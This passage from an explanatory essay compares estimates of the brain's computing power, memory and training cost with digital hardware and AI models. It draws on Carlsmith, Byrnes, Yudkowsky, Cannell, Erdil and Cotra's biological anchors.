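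10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹

calculations a second. Moravec put the brain at roughly 100,000 times the retina's weight, which gave him 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

The retina does more than detect edges and motion, however. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to huge changes in brightness. More recent estimates use artificial neural networks that predict the ganglion cells' actual spikes, and these are far higher. Carlsmith scaled them up by weight, volume, number of neurons, number of synapses and energy use, which gave factors from a thousand to a million:

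| Basis of the estimate | Retina | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: detecting edges and motion | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019): predicting spikes | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Batty and colleagues (2017): predicting spikes | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The higher rows are only weak evidence. The 2019 network needed about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict cells' responses to black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects, can label ten much larger colour images a second with about half as many FLOP/s. EfficientNet-B2 presumably has to detect edges to do this, so the 2019 network probably does far more computation than the retina's job requires.

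It's also unclear how well the retina represents the rest of the brain. Moravec argued that evolution had packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue, because vision matters so much. But the retina probably learns less than the cortex, and it has fewer loops and connections.

EfficientNet-B2 can also be compared with V1, a part of the visual cortex that, according to Carlsmith, has about 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. If the program did all of V1's work, scaling up by the number of neurons would give only about 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. That must be too low, because the visual cortex also helps with prediction, movement and learning, and people recognise distorted pictures that such programs get wrong. Carlsmith takes such comparisons as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

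### Energy and communication

Physics sets an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least

k × T × ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg published a limit of about 2 × 10²², using a smaller minimum energy. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 10²² FLOP/s.

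That condition may not hold, because a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything. Carlsmith still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing power than this limit. The real figure is probably far lower, because neurons spend much of their energy on things other than computing. Byrnes points out that a spike uses more energy the further it travels along an axon, even though it only moves one bit from one place to another.

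The last of the four methods estimates the brain's computing from its communication. The research group AI Impacts estimated that signals cross the brain's connections between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second. The few computers it examined performed about 600 FLOP/s for each such crossing per second. If the brain has the same ratio, it does between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers choose that ratio to suit the programs they expect to run, and there is no particular reason why the brain should share it. Carlsmith reports the calculation but did not check it.

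Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do any task the brain can do. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to write. They are his personal estimates, and neuroscientists haven't settled the question. He finds the arguments that his range is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low.

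### Choosing a level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to emulate a whole brain on a computer. As Carlsmith reports them, their figures depend almost entirely on how much detail the emulation includes:

| What the emulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Chemical reactions of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
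| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most people thought the necessary level of detail lay between individual spikes and metabolism, but the attendees were not a random sample of experts. The figures are also rough. Carlsmith notes that the method used for the others would make the figure for spikes about ten times higher.

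We know the right level of detail for a computer chip, so we can check how far off an estimate at the wrong level would be. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

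It may be hard to find the right level by studying the parts. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. They could observe and change anything in it. They found interesting patterns in the data, but the patterns didn't explain how the chip processes information.

Byrnes introduced his simulated calculator to make this point about overestimates, and in December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, had a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly had trouble reaching full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, rougher imitations with fixes for particular games had run well on 25-megahertz computers, with only small visible differences from the original games.

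His own estimate is therefore low, at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes a second are better guesses than 10¹⁵ and 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. He counts each event as at most one FLOP. He would then divide by perhaps 100, because a program that used the brain's methods directly wouldn't have to simulate neurons. He therefore describes 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper limit.

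In January 2023 he estimated a 75% chance that one gaming computer could run a system as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed. He had in mind a computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and assumed that people would already have spent a few years making the system efficient. He reviewed the estimate in June 2024 and kept it. If it was wrong, he thought the most likely reason was that researchers had missed some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and had made up for it with larger machines.

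The factor of 100 is the weakest part of Byrnes's case, and he says he offers it "without justification". Simulating a chip's parts can take far more computation than doing the chip's job. But engineers design chips so that thousands of transistors together perform one well-defined operation. The brain could evolve without such a clear separation between levels, so skipping its low-level detail may save much less computation.

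Recordings show that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies together, and one study found that about ten variables could describe most of it. If only those variables matter, a model that follows every synapse does far more computing than necessary. Carlsmith says he would look into this first if he had more time.

### How much is one synaptic event worth?

A neuron's dendrites can do some computing of their own, although we have so far treated the neuron as adding up all its inputs in one place. Inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can set off a spike there, which has a larger effect than the same inputs would have if spread out. One set of recordings from live animals found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies. Spikes take a lot of energy, so the ones in dendrites probably do something useful.

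Dendrites might still add little to the total. Suppose a simple model neuron adds 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies a cut-off that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own cut-off, and the cell body adds up the results, Carlsmith calculates that the total rises to 1,120 FLOPs, or 11 more for every branch. A neuron can't have more branches than inputs, so even 1,000 branches would take only about 12,000 FLOPs.

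However, this compares two models that process every input at every step. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike a second, a model that uses one FLOP per spike needs only 1,000 FLOPs a second. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond, at 11 FLOPs each, would add 1.1 million FLOPs a second. So the amount of computing that dendrites add depends more on how often a model has to update them than on how complicated they are. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a model could collect inputs over several steps and then work out all the resulting spikes at once, which would avoid much of this computing.

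The best-known evidence that imitating a neuron takes a lot of computing comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who first released their study in 2019. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to imitate it. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. It predicted the model neuron's spikes almost perfectly, to the millisecond, and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in its voltage.

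Most of the difficulty came from one type of channel, the *NMDA receptor*. It stays open for a relatively long time, and the current it lets through depends on the voltage around it, so inputs affect one another. Without these receptors, a network with a single layer of 128 units between input and output was enough.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to the physical limit. At the firing rates in his range, the network uses between 2 million and 200 million FLOPs per synaptic event. His own estimate is 1 to 100, and Byrnes's is one or less.

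But imitating something can take more computing than the thing itself usefully does. Carlsmith gives the example of a supercomputer that predicts a hurricane. The forecast takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but nobody could use the hurricane to do that arithmetic.

The amount of computing needed also depends on how we imitate the neuron. Beniaguev's group reported that their network ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model it copied. Both imitated the same neuron, so at least one of the two amounts can't be a measure of how much the neuron itself computes. The researchers think an even smaller network would probably do as well.

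They also required more precision than the brain may need. The brain's neurons and synapses are unreliable, so it probably doesn't depend on the exact millisecond of every spike, at least in most areas. Exceptions include the part of an owl's brain that locates sounds using timing differences of less than ten microseconds.

A neuron's small output doesn't establish how much computing it does either. Carlsmith gives rough figures of 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second for a neuron's input and perhaps 10 for its output, and several of his experts thought this pointed to a simple calculation. But a few bits can take a huge amount of work to produce. Factoring one number of about 800 bits took computers the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, but the example shows that we can't infer the amount of work from the size of the input and output.

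Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by teaching a real neuron a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that each synaptic event is equivalent to far more than 100 FLOPs, but Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. Byrnes leans towards a much simpler picture of the neuron, citing a proposal that a dendrite's spikes do little more than combine inputs with AND and OR, though he suspects that they do other things as well.

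For now, Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOPs seems reasonable. The millions of FLOPs implied by Beniaguev's network are what one method needs to copy a neuron very exactly, and nobody has shown that the brain's abilities depend on such exactness.

### Is FLOP/s the right unit?

Some of the brain's operations have no natural equivalent in FLOPs. When two electric currents flow into the same wire, they add up without any circuit to do the addition. A neuron's membrane adds its inputs in the same way. Sarpeshkar has long argued that analog hardware can be very efficient because it uses physics to perform operations like this. If the brain relies on many such operations, a digital machine could need a great deal of computation to imitate it, even if the results are simple.

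For this reason Carlsmith avoids asking how many FLOP/s the brain is "equivalent" to. If the old bridge were steel, it would make little sense to ask how many bricks it was equivalent to, but we could still ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge there. The answer for the brain also depends on whether a machine only has to do the same tasks, has to do them in a similar way, or has to be something engineers could find by training.

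FLOP/s also leaves out memory, and there is a similar dispute about whether to estimate memory by counting parts. One study that Carlsmith cites suggests that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, which comes to about 60 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses. Byrnes thinks that what an adult has learned would fit into far less space, because many synapses store the same thing, as in the visual cortex's many copies of its edge detectors.

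Byrnes first put the total at 10 gigabytes or less. He raised it to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The total affects speed as well as storage. The RTX 4090 reads its memory at about 1,000 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a machine could read 100 gigabytes ten times a second, but 60 terabytes would take a minute.

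## What does the contrast imply for the computing power general intelligence needs?

A machine with fast parts can imitate slow neurons, but the reverse isn't always possible. Some writers conclude that the brain's operation count is an upper limit on the computing power general intelligence needs, and that the real need may be far lower. The upper limit rests on fairly safe assumptions, but it is much less clear how far below it a fast machine could go, because nobody has measured how much of the brain's work is due to the slowness of its neurons.

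### The argument, step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes this argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Spelled out in full, it has six steps:

1. The brain is generally intelligent, and some number of operations per second is enough to do what it does.
2. A machine that does one operation at a time can run any parallel method with the same amount of work.
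3. The reverse fails, because adding more slow parts doesn't speed up a long chain of dependent operations.
4. Neurons are slow, so the brain needs methods with few steps in a row for anything it does quickly.
5. Some methods with few steps take more work than methods with many steps.
6. A machine with fast parts can use the methods with many steps, so it may need fewer operations per second than the brain.

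Yudkowsky compares the brain to an office computer that runs at only 100 ticks a second. Such a computer might need a billion processing cores to run a spreadsheet, but that wouldn't show that spreadsheets inherently need that much computing power. He thinks the conclusion is too obvious to need a "very probably".

The upper limit requires only that some number of operations is enough to match the brain and that a serial machine can carry them out. The claims about slow neurons and shallow methods are reasons to think the true requirement is lower.

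### Copying the brain one operation at a time

To imitate a million neurons that act at once, a serial machine works out the new state of each neuron in turn and keeps the old states in memory until it has finished. Apart from some bookkeeping, the work stays the same, but the time doesn't. If the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single unit that does 3 × 10⁹ a second needs

10¹⁴ / (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 33,000 seconds

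or about nine hours, to imitate one second of brain activity. At 10 milliseconds per link, the brain takes about 100 steps in that second, with 10¹² operations in each. The fast unit gets through only 30 million operations in the time of one such step, so it would take about 33,000 of these units to keep up. The upper limit therefore applies to total operations per second, and a fast clock alone is nowhere near enough to reach the brain's total.

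The limit is also useful only to someone who knows which operations to carry out. Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough assumes the right software. Byrnes describes the view that evolution has filled the brain with so much finely tuned machinery that programmers will take a long time to match its efficiency. He mostly rejects this view because he thinks a small team could find the necessary details by trial and error. If he is wrong, early systems could need far more computing power than the brain. The upper limit could still be correct, because it concerns what is possible with good methods.

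### What slow parts rule out

A chain of 1,000 dependent operations takes about 10 seconds in neurons and less than a millionth of a second on a processor that does 3 billion operations a second. More neurons would only help if the problem could be solved with far fewer sequential steps, and for some problems, such as repeated squaring, nobody has found a way to do that.

The restriction to shallow methods is firm for fast perception, where Feldman's hundred-step rule applies, but weaker for deliberate thought, which can take thousands of neuron steps in a row.

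In a thought experiment, Byrnes imagines a method for interpreting images that needs far fewer operations than the brain uses, but 1,000 steps in a row. At 10 milliseconds a step, it would take 10 seconds per image, so it could never have evolved. Byrnes finds it plausible that long chains of steps aren't much use for interpreting images, but he isn't confident about that, and he is even less confident that this holds for reasoning and planning.

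### How much work do extra steps save?

The saving depends entirely on the problem. In the examples below, the shallow method uses as few steps as it reasonably can, and the deep method works through the problem in order.

| Problem | Work, shallow method | Work, deep method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up 1,024 numbers | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |
| Adding two 1,024-digit binary numbers | 17,408 gates | 5,117 gates | 3.4 |
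| Looking six moves ahead in a game with 30 options per move | 729 million positions | 54,000 positions at best | 13,500 |
| Finding out whether a route exists among 1,000 junctions joined by 10,000 one-way streets | about 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴ | about a million |

In the game, a program that examines one line of play at a time can use its results to skip other lines, while a program that examines every line at once can't skip any. Once the first program finds a reply that wins the queen, it doesn't need to examine the other replies to that move. In the best case, this reduces the 30⁶ positions to 2 × 30³ − 1. Real programs skip fewer positions because they don't always try the best move first. Human players also skip lines this way, so the brain already has some of this advantage.

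The shallow method for finding the route first finds every pair of junctions joined by at most two streets, then by at most four, then eight, and so on for ten rounds. In each round it checks 1,000 possible midpoints for each of a million pairs. If each gate were a neuron, this would take about 20 layers and a fifth of a second, but it would need more than half as many neurons as the cerebral cortex has. The deep method starts at one junction and follows each street once. Other methods fall between these two.

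A brain could also give each junction one neuron and let a wave of activity spread along the streets, which takes little computation. If the route has 30 streets, the wave arrives in about 0.3 seconds. The brain would have to choose between waiting and using a huge circuit only if the route were long and winding. A millionfold saving in computation is therefore possible in principle, but it would be rare if the problems that matter to intelligence mostly involve short chains of steps.

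Chess gives some evidence from an intellectual task. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a "brain" much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than a person. Byrnes finds this plausible, since a strong chess network has perhaps 50 million weights or fewer and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Jacob Cannell (2023) responds to a similar argument about the program AlphaZero in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He says that games like chess and Go are such simple worlds that a large network is wasted on them. Christiano himself thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, and that nobody knows how much better. So chess shows that the brain can be very inefficient at one task, but not that it is inefficient across the whole range of tasks it does.

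### Precision and energy

Yudkowsky points to a similar asymmetry in precision. Exact hardware can easily imitate noisy hardware, but getting exact results from noisy hardware takes many parts. In his example, a 16-bit ripple-carry adder needs 77 gates to compute 16,986 + 11,398, while a person uses a large part of the brain for several seconds and may still get it wrong. Exact hardware therefore saves computing power for any part of intelligence that resembles exact calculation, but not where rough weighted sums are good enough, as they seem to be for recognising a face.

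He also argues that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as the laws of thermodynamics require, largely because neurons have to pump ions back across their membranes after each spike. But this inefficiency is in the energy used per operation, and the brain could still be using as few operations as possible.

Cannell disputes the energy argument. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second on 10 watts, each event uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would reduce that to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which he thinks is too little for reliable computing with ordinary, irreversible circuits.

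### From a 1982 chip to a gaming computer

Yudkowsky has made much bolder claims about how little hardware would be enough. Byrnes quotes a conversation in which Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be surprised if humans eventually got it to run on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

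One objection is that a 286 can't keep up with a camera. A small black-and-white image, 320 by 240, has 76,800 pixels. The chip runs at 12.5 million clock ticks a second, so at 30 images a second it has about five ticks for each pixel, and a single addition takes seven. Even a simple edge filter, which multiplies and adds nine times per pixel, would take 1.1 seconds per image.

A cleverer program can avoid some of this work. If it looks at one pixel in 16, the same filter takes about 0.07 seconds, and once it has found a moving ball, it only has to search nearby. The pixel count therefore rules out processing the whole image, but not all useful vision. Yudkowsky also allowed that his machine might have worse fine motor control.

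Memory is a bigger obstacle. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a system with so little stored knowledge to act like a person. His upper estimate of what an adult has learned is 100 gigabytes, about 6,000 times that limit. The chip is also too slow to make up for missing knowledge by working things out.

A typical home computer from 1995 had about the same amount of working memory, and a hard disk of at most about a gigabyte. Its processor ran at roughly 10⁸ ticks a second, so the claim requires a method that uses about a million times fewer operations a second than the 10¹⁴ in the example above. Extra serial depth can save that much on some problems, but nobody has shown that it can for intelligence as a whole.

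Byrnes is more cautious and thinks that leaving out functions an artificial mind doesn't need, such as smell, would save perhaps a factor of two. He expects the choice of hardware to matter more, because the same high-level method can suit one kind of basic operation far better than another. The factor of 100 he allows for not having to simulate neurons is separate from any saving from serial methods.

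For example, he regards the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the head that contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, as a massive workaround for signal delays. A common view is that the cerebellum learns to predict the results of movements, so that the brain can correct them before the slower signals from the senses arrive. A computer with fast wires might not need such a structure. But most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells with only a handful of inputs each, so leaving it out would save a much smaller share of the brain's synaptic events than of its neurons.

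Byrnes has also imagined an intelligent machine that combines a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. The serial processor would run the few parts of the computation that benefit from long chains of steps, while the rest stayed parallel. This seems the most plausible use of serial speed because it doesn't require a serial replacement for vision or memory. Ordinary computers already pair AI chips with conventional processors, but nobody knows which parts of general intelligence the serial processor should run.

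### Why chips became parallel

Cannell thinks Yudkowsky's argument has the economics of hardware backwards. A purely serial processor would use the nearly 100 billion transistors on a modern chip to carry out one instruction per tick, while an AI chip can use them to do hundreds of thousands of operations per tick. Cannell accepts that parallel methods need "somewhat more work" and are harder to design, but he considers these drawbacks small compared with the gains in speed and energy efficiency.

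A fast serial unit does about 5 × 10⁹ operations a second and an H100 does about 10¹⁵, so a serial method finishes first only if it needs at least roughly 200,000 times fewer operations. In the table, the game search doesn't achieve that reduction even in its best case, but the route search does. Yudkowsky and Cannell can both be right about the same machine, because Yudkowsky is counting operations and Cannell is counting the resources those operations take.

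Recent AI partly supports both Cannell and Yudkowsky. Cannell pointed out in 2023 that the most successful systems were simulations of shallow, highly parallel circuits, and that transformers don't have loops. Since then, developers have gained a great deal by having models write long chains of thought, one step after another. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes this extra computation at the time of use, which arrived around 2024, as one of only two real breaks in the trends so far. But the model still runs a highly parallel computation for every step it writes, so these systems need many more operations than a lean serial program of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind.

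### The memory bottleneck

A chip can reach its peak arithmetic rate only if memory supplies numbers fast enough. In an earlier post that Byrnes quotes, Cannell says that a graphics chip of around 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. At two bytes per weight, that is 5 × 10¹¹ weights a second. If the chip uses each weight it fetches for one multiplication and one addition, it does only 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of its peak.

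The chip can keep its arithmetic units busy only if it uses each weight about a thousand times before fetching the next. Data centres manage this by answering many users at once with the same model. A single mind offers fewer chances to reuse weights. If every synaptic event needs one byte from memory, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second would need the memory bandwidth of 10 to 1,000 such chips, even though one chip could do all the additions. The brain avoids this problem because each synapse both stores its weight and applies it.

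Byrnes thinks the bottleneck is less serious than this, because a brain stores much less information than its number of synapses suggests and uses little of it at any moment. For example, someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a drawing from their schooldays until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched everything it stores several times a second, the person would notice the resemblance without the friend's help.

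Cannell criticised a draft of Byrnes's post, arguing that compressing the brain's memory would increase the computation needed to use it. He also estimated that training a general intelligence would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of their memory. Byrnes replied with a comparison to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that stores its knowledge compactly. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work at 10¹³ FLOP/s and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the thought uses 3 × 10¹² FLOPs. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 uses about a tenth of that.

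His figure for GPT-3 looks too low. With 175 billion weights, the forward pass alone takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, and the backward pass used in training adds roughly twice that. GPT-3's advantage over the brain is then closer to threefold than tenfold. That advantage also depends on treating one pass as one thought, which is hard to justify when a model may need hundreds of passes to answer a question. The comparison provides no evidence that compact storage takes a lot of computation, but it is too rough to rule that out.

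### Does a faster clock mean faster thought?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a claim about speed in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even an unusually fast neuron spikes about a hundred times a second. If it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, they argue, a machine could still think about 10,000 times as fast as a person:

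10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) had already objected to comparisons of this kind, because almost nothing useful happens in one tick of an AI chip's clock. On Nvidia's A100, reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. Any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

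A large language model might have 100 layers with at least two matrix multiplications in a row in each. A forward pass then takes

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

so the model can write at most 50 tokens a second in one chain. That is about 37 words a second, or nearly 20 times the rate of an expert typist, but nowhere near 10,000 times.

However, the chip can exceed 50 tokens a second if it is used less efficiently. At Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same pass takes 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. In May 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 1,000 tokens a second for one user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and about 2,500 on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. The higher rate is roughly 900 times the typist's. Llama 4 Maverick uses only 17 billion weights per token, though, and many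 larger models run at tens to a few hundred tokens a second.

Erdil also calculated that the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models thought faster than people. But this calculation covers total work and leaves out depth. A single pass through a 61-layer model would take a chain of neurons nearly four seconds. A brain wired to run such a model could handle thousands of separate texts at once, but each text would grow by only one token every four seconds.

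The book's figure of 1,000 operations per spike is reasonable as a measure of depth. Adding 10,000 inputs in pairs takes 14 rounds, so 1,000 ticks leave plenty of time for a weighted sum and a threshold. Each link in the chain would take a microsecond instead of 10 milliseconds, again 10,000 times faster.

Speeding up a brain is difficult because it does so much computation in parallel. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running it at 10,000 times its normal speed takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the peak rate of about 10,000 H100s. The chips would also have to exchange results within a microsecond at every step, and light travels only 300 metres in that time. A single H100 at its peak rate would run the same brain only at normal speed, despite its fast clock.

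The claim is therefore plausible as a description of what transistors allow, given a lot of special hardware, but not of how fast today's AI systems think. Words per second are also an imperfect measure of thinking speed, because a model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that a person solves at a glance, or write an essay in the time a person takes to plan the first sentence.

### What a lifetime of learning costs

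Running a trained mind and training it are different problems. A simple estimate for training multiplies the brain's computing by the time a person takes to grow up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOPs

With Carlsmith's wider range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the result is 10²² to 10²⁶. Cannell allows for the differences between brains and graphics chips and gets 10²⁴ to 10²⁶.

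Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the lifetime estimate in a 2020 report on when AI would transform the world. The estimate was one of several *biological anchors*, or guesses based on biology about how much computing power would be needed. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review by Alexander, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052, and a nearly 80% chance by the end of the century.

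Cotra gave the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight. According to Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), she also multiplied it by a factor centred on 1,000, which raises it to about 10²⁷ FLOPs. One of her reasons was that AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and another was that human technology typically takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as its natural counterpart. She also doubted the estimate because 10²⁴ FLOPs would have cost only about $10 million in 2019, and companies that could easily have afforded it hadn't produced a transformative system.

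Byrnes thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's figure is already in FLOPs on digital hardware, so it includes the extra computation needed to imitate neurons on chips. Byrnes would use a factor below 1, because a program can replace a circuit of neurons with something simpler. For instance, a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm might become one line of code that calculates a sine wave. He also rejects the argument based on what companies had failed to do by 2019, because they could not have run a learning method that had not been discovered. His case assumes that the brain's learning method differs fundamentally from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually understand it.

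Cotra judged AI to be a few hundred times worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reproduces in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contain little information about the learning methods of 2020.

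Yudkowsky objects to the whole approach because the computing power that AGI (artificial general intelligence) needs depends on how much its builders know, and nobody knows how that requirement falls as knowledge improves. A graph of computing power over time therefore can't show when AGI will arrive, however regular it looks.

Alexander defends Cotra's method more than her date. He argues that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more computing, as she expected, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the model's results. He attributes her late date mainly to one parameter, the yearly gain in training efficiency from better methods. Her forecast and a later version of her model both put this gain at about 1.3-fold, but it was actually about 3-fold. Hardware use also grew faster than expected. Together, these made effective computing grow 10.7-fold a year instead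 of 3.6-fold, which over six years is a factor of 1.5 million instead of about 2,200.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating how much computing power AGI requires was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander's correction leaves that estimate largely untested, because a model can give a sensible date when its errors in the requirement and the growth rate offset each other.

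### Models that have passed the lifetime estimate

The largest AI models have used far more than 10²⁴ FLOPs. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for the GPT models and Grok 4, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from its published size and training data.

| Model | Training FLOPs | Compared with the lifetime estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | one third |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
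| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models. If training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch's data, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, slightly more than Cotra's adjusted lifetime estimate.

GPT-4 shows that 20 times the lifetime estimate wasn't enough with the methods of 2023. The research group METR found that GPT-4 could complete only half of the tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the same measure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as long as METR's tasks can measure reliably. The improvement came from better methods as well as more computing, so we can't infer from it how much computing is necessary.

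These models also can't show that 10²⁴ FLOPs is too little. The lifetime estimate is about what a good enough learning method could do, and the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with about a sixth of the training computation.

The brain also does far more computing than the models for each token of language it takes in. Someone who hears or reads 50,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 550 million words, or roughly 730 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion, about 20,000 times as many. Dividing the brain's 10²⁴ FLOPs by the person's tokens gives about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per token, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ in the model's training. Much of the brain's computing goes to seeing and moving, so this isn't a fair measure of how thoroughly people process language. But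 it does suggest that today's training methods make up for learning less from each example by using many more examples.

Brains and AI also differ enormously in how much computing training takes relative to running. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computing as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky suggested that this ratio might be several hundred million. One proposed explanation is that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years but can't live that long. Byrnes thinks this may explain some of the difference but doubts that it explains most of it, partly because people's skills often stop improving well within a lifetime.

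### How long a chain is a lifetime?

Training has a depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, as well as a total number of operations. At 10 milliseconds per step, 30 years of brain activity is a chain of about 10¹¹ steps. DeepSeek-V3 processed about 63 million tokens at a time for most of its training, so it updated its weights roughly 240,000 times. If each update takes about 730 weighted sums in a row, counting the forward and backward passes, the whole training run is a chain of fewer than 200 million steps. That is over 500 times shorter than the brain's chain, although the training took about three times as many operations as the lifetime estimate for the brain.

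Current methods can spread training over thousands of chips because they learn from millions of tokens before each update. A brain-like method that had to learn from one experience at a time might not allow this. Its training time would depend on how fast a machine could take each step. At 100 microseconds per step, Erdil's figure for an efficient matrix multiplication, 10¹¹ steps take about four months. Byrnes reaches a similar figure from AlphaStar, a game-playing program whose training used about 10²³ FLOPs in 14 days. Ten times as much computation, enough for a 30-year upbringing, would take 140 days at the same rate, provided that the brain's way of learning can run in parallel as well as AlphaStar's did.
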